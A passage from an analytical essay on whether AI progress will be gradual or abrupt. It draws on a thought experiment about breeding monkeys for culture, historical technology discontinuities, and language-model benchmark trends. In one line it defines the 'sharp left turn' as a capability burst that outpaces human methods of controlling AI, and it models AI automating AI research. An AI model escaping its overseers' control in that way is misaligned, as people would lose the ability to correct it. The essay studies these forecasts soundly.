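Among our ancestors, the metrics closest to civilisation, such as technology, rose latest and fastest. If a breeder's monkeys grew larger brains at a steady rate, they would match our ancestors' brain growth, but this wouldn't show that the monkeys' technology would develop any more smoothly than ours.

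### Three explanations, three predictions

Ngo divides the abilities behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. Parrots can form words, but they also lack even a rudimentary language. He considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and gives each a rough probability of being the most important. The predictions in the last column assume that the breeder rewards cultural skills from the start.

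| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What the breeder should expect |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't useful until general and social skills are better | 40% | Better copying and teaching, but little benefit until the other skills improve |
| Selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Steady improvement from the start |
| It is too complex for animals with their present skills to acquire | 15% | Little response at first, then faster progress once the other skills are in place |

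The two explanations that predict a late rise add up to 55 per cent. This fits Ngo's slight leaning, although he doesn't derive it this way. The sum is a weak guide because a breeder could also reward memory and social skills. If the first explanation is right, that might shorten the long wait without making the rise gentler.

The third explanation is the hardest to assess. Ngo notes that human infants learn language easily. If this ability depended on earlier selection for general cognitive skills, chimpanzees might find it very hard to acquire. He also asks whether the nested structure of grammar needed complex new adaptations or simply reflects how our ancestors already thought. In the second case, a breeder might get grammar quickly from monkeys whose thinking had developed far enough.

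In favour of the second explanation, Ngo found it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong selection. At 25 years per generation, 4,000 years is 160 generations, not many more than the Illinois breeders needed to quadruple the oil in maize. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) gives a reason why that selection might not have occurred naturally. In its model, accurate copying evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and more reliably when the skills are simple and the problems easy. These restrictions could explain why many animals learn from one another but few accumulate what they learn, whereas a breeder could favour accurate copying under any conditions.

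### How accurately must a monkey copy?

Ngo supports the first explanation with a calculation about copying. If each animal in a chain learns a skill correctly from the one before with probability f, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − f). Raising f from 90 to 95 per cent doubles that average from 10 to 20, which gives the group twice as long to improve the skill before losing it. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful.

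How accuracy responds to selection determines whether a breeder would see a jump. If accuracy rises by one percentage point a generation, from 50 to 99 per cent, more than half of the chain's growth comes in the last generation, because the formula is the same as for the society that kept a fraction of its knowledge. If selection removes 5 per cent of the remaining errors each generation, the chain grows by about 5 per cent each time for 76 generations, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second case seems more likely near the limit, since the low-oil maize also responded more slowly as its oil content approached zero.

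Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how a group's whole stock of skills changes. Each group began with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 events, it invented a skill from scratch, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. A low loss rate represented accurate copying. Complex culture developed only if losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it increased greatly as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss rate alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in how cumulative the culture became, compared with 30 per cent for the rate of combination. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

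A threshold near one half follows from the way the model counts skills. If every creative event succeeds, the number of skills changes on average by:

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r per event

When the loss rate, r, is 0.6, the group keeps losing the skills it has. At 0.4 it gains about one skill every five events, or 1,000 over the whole run, and at 0.3 it gains about 2,000. A breeder who lowered the loss rate steadily would see almost nothing until it reached one half. From then on, each reduction would add about as much as the last, so the total would rise steadily without a sudden jump.

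But once a group has crossed the threshold, its culture grows without any further change in the animals, so the breeder could stop selecting and still see a steep rise. Accurate copying doesn't guarantee such a rise, though. Lewis and Laland compared two sets of groups with the same loss rate of 0.4, assuming that events come faster as skills accumulate. The number of skills grew exponentially when inventions from scratch made up a sixth of the creative events and combinations and modifications made up the rest, but growth levelled off when inventions from scratch made up half.

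A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so each skill might have its own threshold, and the number of skills might rise gradually. Ngo called this a good point, but thought copying accuracy would matter more when some skills are needed to learn others.

Suppose a skill has n steps, each skilled monkey has two pupils, and a pupil gets each step right with probability a. The skill tends to survive if aⁿ, the chance that a pupil gets every step right, is more than one half.

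| Longest skill that survives | Accuracy needed at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 50% |
| 3 steps | 79% |
| 6 steps | 89% |
| 7 steps | 91% |
| 18 steps | 96% |

The commenter is right that longer skills become possible one at a time. But raising accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent adds only two steps to the longest skill, while raising it from 89 to 96 per cent adds twelve. In this example, that second gain, of seven percentage points, covers the whole range from the longest early toolmaking sequences to the longest recent ones. Nobody knows how accurate early toolmakers were, and Lewis and Laland noted that copying accuracy had not been estimated even for living species.

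Another simulation gives the breeder a clearer advantage. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, if most animals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85 per cent. If most animals began by learning alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers admit they may have exaggerated this effect by "stacking the deck" against social learning, but other models also contain a fitness valley between learning alone and cumulative culture. A breeder could take her monkeys across such a valley because she chooses the parents. Monkeys already learn from one another, which makes the valley shallower.

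### Culture in other animals

The breeder could begin sooner if ordinary animals already showed anything like cumulative culture. Lewis and Laland cite 39 traditions that chimpanzees follow in some places but not in others, and macaque monkeys that wash sweet potatoes. Some New Caledonian crows make tools with stepped edges, which look like an improvement on plainer ones. But a single animal might have invented any of these, so they don't prove that later animals built on what earlier ones did.

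When researchers repeatedly replace one bird in a pair of homing pigeons with a newcomer, the pairs' routes become more direct over successive generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that many researchers accept this as a simple form of cumulative culture. Its simulated birds improved their routes in the same way, without sophisticated communication or thought. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, each baboon's responses became the next baboon's task, and the behaviour grew more structured along the chain. Because baboons are monkeys, Ngo's breeder could measure this kind of change from the start.

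Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the team trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. Bridges and colleagues built a two-step box that untrained bumblebee colonies never opened. They had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train bees to open it, but some untrained bees then learned from the trained ones without that reward.

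In both cases a human supplied the invention, so neither experiment shows animals accumulating improvements by themselves. The experiments do suggest that copying can be useful to animals that are far from human, but they are less informative about long sequences of skills. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes chimpanzees as maintaining simple traditions, whereas humans keep improving theirs. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that teaching and language make improvements more likely to accumulate in laboratory tasks such as making hand-axes and baskets. The same review says that people can improve a design over several generations without understanding why it works, so the breeder might not have to wait for the monkeys to evolve reasoning.

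### What breeding for mental traits has done

Breeders have selected animals for mental traits, though never for anything as broad as civilisation. In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats according to how many wrong turns they took in a maze. By the seventh generation his "bright" and "dull" lines hardly overlapped, and further selection did little to widen the gap.

In 1949 L. V. Searle tested both lines on other tasks and found that the bright rats were not generally cleverer. They did no better in some other mazes, and the lines also differed in how strongly food motivated them and in what frightened them. Tryon had a graded measure and made fast progress on it, but much of that progress was specific to his maze. A breeder who tested monkeys with one kind of puzzle could likewise see smooth progress on that puzzle but little progress towards civilisation.

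Brain size also responds quickly to selection. Kotrschal and colleagues reported in 2013 that two generations of selection on guppies produced large-brained and small-brained lines that differed by about 9 per cent in brain size relative to body size. If the large-brained line accounted for half of that difference and kept up the same pace, its brains would triple in size in about 50 generations. That is not far from the 75 calculated from Gingerich's step size, although a real line would almost certainly slow down before then.

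Large-brained females did better at learning to distinguish numbers, though critics doubted that one test could show better cognition in general. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. Because of such drawbacks, natural selection might eliminate a change that a breeder would keep, as Christiano's argument requires.

The best-known experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959, when Dmitri Belyaev started breeding farm foxes to be less afraid of people. Tameness increased rapidly. In 2005 Hare and colleagues reported that young foxes from this line followed human pointing about as well as puppies did, although nobody had selected them for it. This suggests that a social skill useful for learning can improve as a by-product of selection for temperament.

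Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in Canada, where people had already bred them for decades. Some of the floppy ears and unusual coats that others had credited to the experiment were there before it began. This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer, but it means they didn't start out wild, so the speed of the change is a poor guide to what a breeder could do with wild monkeys.

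None of these programmes selected for teaching, imitation or the accumulation of skills. They suggest that a breeder could change monkeys' brains and temperament gradually within tens of generations, but not that culture would follow at the same pace.

### Why "simple changes" led to opposite conclusions

Ngo put the chance at 50 per cent that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. His readers disagreed about whether the existence of such changes would be evidence for or against abrupt progress in AI. One reasoned that if there were no such changes, human ancestors must have crossed some sharp transition, so AI systems probably would too. Others thought the existence of such changes would favour abrupt progress, because a simple change that transformed our ancestors could have a counterpart in AI. If only complicated changes could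 produce a leap, they saw little reason to expect anyone to find them.

Ngo replied that by a "simple" change he meant one that moderate selection for culture could produce in a fairly short period, perhaps 100,000 years. On that definition, answering yes supports Christiano, because it means evolution had been passing over an easily reached improvement. The other readers took "simple" to mean a small change with an enormous effect, which suggests a steep landscape.

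Both meanings can apply to the same change. Suppose 1,000 generations of selection turn monkeys with no lasting culture into monkeys that can accumulate it. If we score this ability from 0 to 100, the score might rise by a tenth of a point each generation, or it might stay at zero for 999 generations and then jump to 100. Either way, the change is simple in Ngo's sense because it takes the same short period of selection. So if the answer is yes, the breeder would get there sooner, but whether her progress would be smoother depends on whether part of the change brings part of the benefit.

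### What the breeder would have to recognise

Natural selection may have begun to favour culture gradually. Key describes a loop in which people with hands better suited to tools had more offspring, later generations used tools better, and their growing dependence on tools strengthened selection for such hands. Püschel and colleagues say the accelerating growth of brains fits this kind of feedback.

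In a simple version of the loop, culture starts at 1 unit and grows by 1 per cent a generation, because the pressure to improve it is proportional to the amount already present. A breeder's selection adds a constant 0.1 units a generation to this natural growth.

| Path | Generations from 1 to 100 units | Generations from 50 to 100 units | Share of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feedback alone | 461 | 69 | 15% |
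| Feedback plus the breeder | 230 | 61 | 26% |

The breeder's path is smoother on an ordinary scale because she shortens the slow beginning. Nature's path is smoother on a logarithmic scale, where it is a straight line, while hers rises by about 11 per cent a generation at first and slows to about 1 per cent. The breeder's path would be smoother on both scales if natural selection had begun to favour culture only after a long time.

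The breeder also has to recognise improvements before they produce better tools. If she scored only finished stone tools, she would have had little guidance for most of the first 1.5 million years of our own record, because the tools stayed within the range of what apes and untrained people can make. Some of the important changes were physical. Key suggests that using a hammerstone may have been impossible until earlier tool use had selected for a more powerful thumb. A breeder who selected only for intelligence might therefore reject monkeys whose hands were better suited to using tools.

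To reward copying directly, she could pass a skill along a chain of monkeys from one family and count the attempts before it was lost. This is a graded measure, but chance affects it strongly. She would need about 20 chains from each family to distinguish one that copies with 95 per cent accuracy from one that copies with 90 per cent. Distinguishing 91 from 90 per cent would take about 650 chains from each family, or some 7,000 lessons. She would also need to test several skills, or she might repeat Tryon's mistake.

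With measures like these, Shah's prediction seems more likely than Ngo's for the early part of the path, because monkeys already copy one another and a breeder could select for small improvements that natural selection did not favour. The later part is much less certain, because skills with more steps become possible in quicker succession as copying approaches perfection, and once culture begins to accumulate, it can change faster than the monkeys do.

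## Has progress been smooth where people aim at the goal, in technology and in AI?

Inventors usually know what they want. A gunsmith who wants a gun that fires faster can test each design and keep the faster ones. Christiano's case for gradual progress in AI relies on this kind of selection, since he expects developers to judge their systems by usefulness throughout. The history of technology is therefore the largest body of evidence about directed search, and AI now provides some as well.

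### A survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected inventions that might have caused one, partly by offering the public a bounty for suggestions, and then looked for metrics with historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and book production. Because they were looking for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

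*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020), from AI Impacts, found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, spread over 20 of the 38 trends it studied. Of these, 39 were worth more than a hundred years. Many of the 88 came from sparse or noisy records where the earlier trend was hard to establish, and only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, occurred in 12 trends (32 per cent), and supplied 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* rated 12 of 50 technologies as big discontinuities and roughly estimated that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 per cent of the technologies. The way each project chose its cases probably explains part of the gap between 8 and 32 per cent.

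The jumps varied with the type of metric, which is the result most relevant to direct selection. The researchers called a metric a feature if it is desirable but isn't the main purpose of the work, like the size of a ship. They called it a performance proxy if it roughly measures that purpose, like the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
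|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 11 (69%) |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 0.6 | 1 (13%) |

Christiano's rule predicts this pattern, because performance proxies are closer to what inventors are trying to improve. If the type of metric made no difference, the chance that all six performance proxies would be among the 11 product trends without a large discontinuity would be about 0.6 per cent. But that calculation treats the trends as independent, and several measure nearly the same thing. The heights of structures and the sizes of warships account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities. The records also differ in length, and thousands of years of building give more opportunities for a jump than 34 years of computer chess. Features are sometimes targets too, since some builders badly want the tallest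 tower. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into raising them.

The number of jumps in ship size also depends on the assumed trend. The Royal Navy's largest ships show 17 discontinuities in the two measures of size if the researchers assume linear or exponential growth, but none if they assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

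### Low effort and physical thresholds

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why most technologies should improve gradually. They combine many small innovations, and people can usually get fairly good results without some of them. Martin's example is guns. Early guns were worse than crossbows. By the fifteenth century, the arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed. AI Impacts' data also fit this pattern for one later step. Breech-loading rifles don't seem to have caused a jump in firing rate, since other guns of the time already fired about as fast.

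Martin gives two reasons why a technology might leap rather than progress smoothly. The first is that hardly anyone is working on it, so a small team can make several breakthroughs before others catch up. Within a few years, the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control an aircraft, when very little of the world's research went into flight. Martin attributes most of that leap to low effort, though he adds that there isn't much between gliding and flying.

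His other reason is a physical threshold, as with nuclear weapons. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a partly successful bomb design may produce no nuclear explosion.

If more people had tried to build aircraft earlier, aircraft would probably have developed over more years. A nuclear bomb would still have required a critical mass. Low effort is like Christiano's late switch in selection, while a physical threshold is like the steep landscape that Yudkowsky describes. The ten events behind the large, robust jumps include examples of both.

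| Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New kind of technology |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New kind of technology |
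| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of a military payload | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| First nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New energy source with a threshold |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military aim |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
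| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Martin says the survey confirms that jumps usually happen where physical facts imply them. This explanation fits about six of the ten events, but not the *Great Eastern* or the Paris Gun. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Its payload was small and it could hit only targets the size of a city, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. In both cases, someone suddenly gave high priority to a quantity that others had treated as one consideration among several.

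Transatlantic flight shows how a threshold on one metric can hide gradual progress on another. The Wrights' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The *Daily Mail*'s prize rewarded only a completed crossing, but engineers could measure speed and range on every shorter flight. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, and its size was 19 years.

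Nuclear weapons also look less sudden on some metrics than on others. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. That increase would have taken about 5,600 years if the earlier growth had continued exponentially, or three million years if it had continued linearly. AI Impacts' own fit gives about 7,000 years. The group found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, but its evidence on cost is weak.

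Effort surged at the same time. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and scientists seem not to have understood that a bomb was possible until it was already worth a huge effort. So fission is not quite the pure example of a physical threshold that Martin takes it to be.

### What researchers overlook

People who aim at a goal may still miss the best way to reach it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gave only 30 per cent credence to the idea that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. His main example is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Researchers dismissed its potential after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo also suspects that we wouldn't have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees if we had never seen any cultural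 learning.

A commenter combined this figure with Ngo's 50 per cent credence that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at culture. If Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, it has only a 15 per cent chance of working. Ngo replied that he was four levels deep in arguments and rebuttals, so even a strong conclusion at that level should have little effect on the original question. The commenter's calculation also assumes that overlooked ideas would defeat Christiano's argument, which Shah denies.

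Ngo expected Christiano to reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause sharp changes in important metrics once someone finds them. AI's history partly supports this. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made important progress in ImageNet, a picture-labelling contest. Researchers had long neglected neural networks, but AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend. However, the contest had just two years of earlier results, so we can't tell from them how picture recognition might have developed if researchers had never lost interest in neural networks.

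Progress was uneven in superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and the next year another worked above 90. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the second discovery equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The mistaken belief in a limit may have kept the record low, though we don't know how many of the better materials someone could have found earlier.

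#### When computing power keeps growing

Ngo thinks AI differs from most technologies because it depends directly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. If insight and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing power should smooth out progress even when ideas arrive irregularly. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that arrives late could cause a larger jump because there is more computing power for it to use. Ngo was very uncertain, but his best guess was that AI had moved towards the second situation, because researchers now use fewer task-specific rules.

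In a simple model, the size of a new idea's effect depends on how the idea combines with computing power. If performance equals computing power raised to the power 0.3, and computing power grows tenfold every two years, performance rises by about 41 per cent a year. The table shows the jump caused by each of three possible ideas, measured in years of progress at that rate.

| What the new idea does | Found when computing power is 10,000 | Found eight years later |
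|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 units of performance | 5.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Doubles performance | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Raises the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 | 5.3 years | 10.7 years |

An idea that doubles performance causes the same proportional jump whenever someone finds it. Only the third idea becomes more disruptive the later someone finds it, because it makes additional computing power more productive. Ngo's argument therefore depends on overlooked ideas of that kind.

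AI Impacts gives a partial answer: if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using very large amounts of it, leaving no large unused supply to release. This doesn't fully answer Ngo's case, because the missing idea might be what makes so much hardware worth buying.

#### The wrong target

Ngo's other doubts concern how developers build AI systems. Training sets most of the details of a modern system automatically, and people understand those details less well than engineers understand an ordinary machine, so they can more easily miss an important idea. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and training will then produce somewhat different ones. He suggested that they might train a system on the tasks that are easiest to measure and hope that its skills carry over, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3. Training would then select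 for something other than the usefulness developers want, much as natural selection favoured offspring and eventually produced science.

Shah replied that this would be more convincing if Ngo could show that people, like evolution, are not selecting for intelligence. As in their dispute over evolution, he thought that what a process selects for mattered more than how competent the process is.

Both arguments seem right about different stages of the work. Within a single training run, the target may be a poor substitute for usefulness, as Ngo says. Between runs, developers compare whole systems and drop the less useful ones, as Shah says. Selection between runs can smooth progress only if developers compare systems often enough and a somewhat worse system is already somewhat useful. Ngo himself gives a reason to expect the second condition to hold: people can do whatever an AI system can't,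 whereas a wild animal has to manage everything itself.

### Learning that outlives the learner

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) explains the human jump differently. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted burst of general ability in AI that outpaces the methods people use to control it.

Pope notes that most of what an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies, and its genes pass on very little of it. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes only one adjustment. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved gradually, but the improvement mattered little until culture let learning accumulate across generations.

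The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. It is based on the assumption that one adjustment in a brain achieves as much as one generation of selection, and nobody knows the real ratio.

According to Pope, AI developers don't discard learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, rather than giving billions of times more of it to short-lived learners that they then delete. He cites a training method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner stage than in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner stage. Carrying over old learning to new models, which start from scratch, would add comparatively little because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last.

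Christiano also expects gradual progress in AI, but Pope's reasoning implies that the breeder of Ngo's monkeys would still see a jump. She might reach the start of cumulative culture sooner, but culture would then produce progress faster than her breeding could.

Critics doubt that the bottleneck was as tight as Pope describes. Many animals learn from their parents. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about one neuron in ten responds both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which suggests plenty of capacity for imitation. Pope answers that such channels were full, so they gave each generation a fixed advantage instead of a growing one. In the earlier formula for retained knowledge, a group's knowledge also levels off unless the group keeps everything. This makes Pope's account coherent but doesn't explain why retention improved so much in our ancestors.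 Fire, language, cooperation in larger groups or some early cultural discovery might have come first.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that Pope's conclusion is too strong even if his explanation is largely correct. If civilisation had emerged through millions of years of steady progress, we would have counted that as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so its abrupt emergence must be some evidence against it. This argument is correct for someone who doesn't know why the human jump happened. If we were certain of Pope's mechanism, and certain that AI lacks it, the history would give us no further evidence about AI. Since we are certain of neither, the human jump is still some evidence that progress in AI will be abrupt.

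Later changes in AI have also tested Pope's contrast. Some models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a commenter on his essay asked whether this brings back an inner learner that does much of the learning. Another replied that training can adjust the model based on what it wrote in the chain, whereas evolution can't copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it learned in training when the chain ends.

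*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) focuses instead on autonomous learning, including the human ability to notice whether ideas fit together and make sense. A system that gained this ability could make its own leap even if Pope is right about culture. The paper also argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI development.

#### When AI works on AI

Pope thinks progress could be very fast if AI systems do AI research or look for new training data themselves. In the first case, he thinks it would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. The *Response* argues that both activities closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, which Pope thinks caused the human jump.

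A gradual handover could still produce a late, steep rise. Suppose AI completes a share s of research tasks in no time, while people take as long as before over the rest. Research then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the share of tasks automated rises by one percentage point a month, half of the final speed-up comes in the last month, as the share goes from 98 to 99 per cent. The speed-up is more gradual if the last tasks are much harder to automate. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate. Whether progress will be gradual therefore depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated, not simply on whether there is a feedback loop.

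### Falling loss and leaping scores

Language models provide a direct test of Christiano's distinction between target and untargeted metrics. During the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word or part that came next. Loss is the target metric at this stage, so skills such as arithmetic and translation are untargeted.

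Loss has generally fallen smoothly as developers used more computing power. In its paper on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, OpenAI reports that it reliably predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Those predictions would have failed if the trends had jumped within that range.

Test scores have looked less regular. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones did far better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can get more of each answer right while its score stays near zero.

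Suppose an answer has ten words, the loss is the same for every word, and that loss halves each time computing power rises a hundredfold. The chance that all ten words are correct is then e^(−10 × loss).

| Computing power | Loss per word | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 37% |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 61% |

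On a linear scale, the score stays near zero and then climbs, although nothing special happens to the model at any point. On a logarithmic scale, the score rises fastest at the beginning, increasing 55-fold in the first step and less than twofold in the last.

A leap in scores can still matter even if a different scoring method shows gradual progress. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is nearly right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of usefulness. But language models have an advantage over the strings in the Royal Road experiments, which earned nothing for an unfinished block. Training rewards a language model for each small improvement in its predictions, so partial progress can build up before it shows in the test score.

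Ngo's worry about the wrong target also applies here, because a smooth loss curve shows steady improvement on the training target but doesn't show when a particular skill will become useful. AI Impacts raises a similar question about AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with the same method. AlphaZero may have been a leap in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts had not checked whether anyone had put much effort into that goal before.

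### An index and a single test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

By Martin's definition, a sudden change of rate counts as a discontinuity, but the index's change is small compared with those in AI Impacts' survey. After the first ceramic superconductors, the temperature record for superconductivity rose 14 times as fast as before. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from growing by 1.8 miles an hour per year to growing by 164. After its change of pace, the index gained less than one extra year of progress per year. If nobody had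 measured it between April 2024 and September 2026, the accumulated discontinuity would be a little over two years of progress.

That is well below the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to report a discontinuity, but the threshold may be too high for AI, where two years of progress can transform what systems do. In bridge building, ten years of earlier progress might add only a few metres to a span.

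The record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, is much more dramatic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these best scores during 2026. The last column divides each score by its shortfall from 100 per cent, which converts the bounded score into odds.

| Date | Best score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.7 |

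The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month in the first four months and about 24 a month in the following six weeks, more than tripling its speed. Measured in odds, the pace hardly changed. The odds grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, multiplying by about 86 in the first and about 4 in the second. A score bounded between 0 and 100 tends to move slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle, even if the underlying ability improves steadily.

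This doesn't mean the progress was slow, and three readings are too few to establish a trend. Odds also exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale. On the same day in September, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 per cent in a different test set-up that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. That change of set-up raised the odds by more than all the progress since March. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score for like-for-like comparisons.

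Scores on new tests often start near zero because test designers want problems that current systems fail. Once a test is public, developers can start aiming at it. The rapid rise in scores could therefore have come from developers selecting for the test late, helped by skills the systems already had, just as Shah's physicist already had useful skills when he turned to algebra.

Epoch's index has the opposite weakness, because averaging can hide jumps. If scores on a hundred tests each went from 0 to 100 per cent in a single month, with a different test jumping each month, their average would rise by one point a month for more than eight years. Someone who needed one particular skill would still see a sudden change.

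But averaging can't hide every jump. Yudkowsky proposes a threshold where general intelligence starts to work and many abilities improve together. If AI systems crossed a threshold like that, scores on a large share of the tests should jump at about the same time, and the index would jump too unless most of its tests were already near their maximum score or still far too hard. The index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, which is some evidence against a recent jump in general ability, though not against jumps in individual skills or a threshold that AI has yet to reach.
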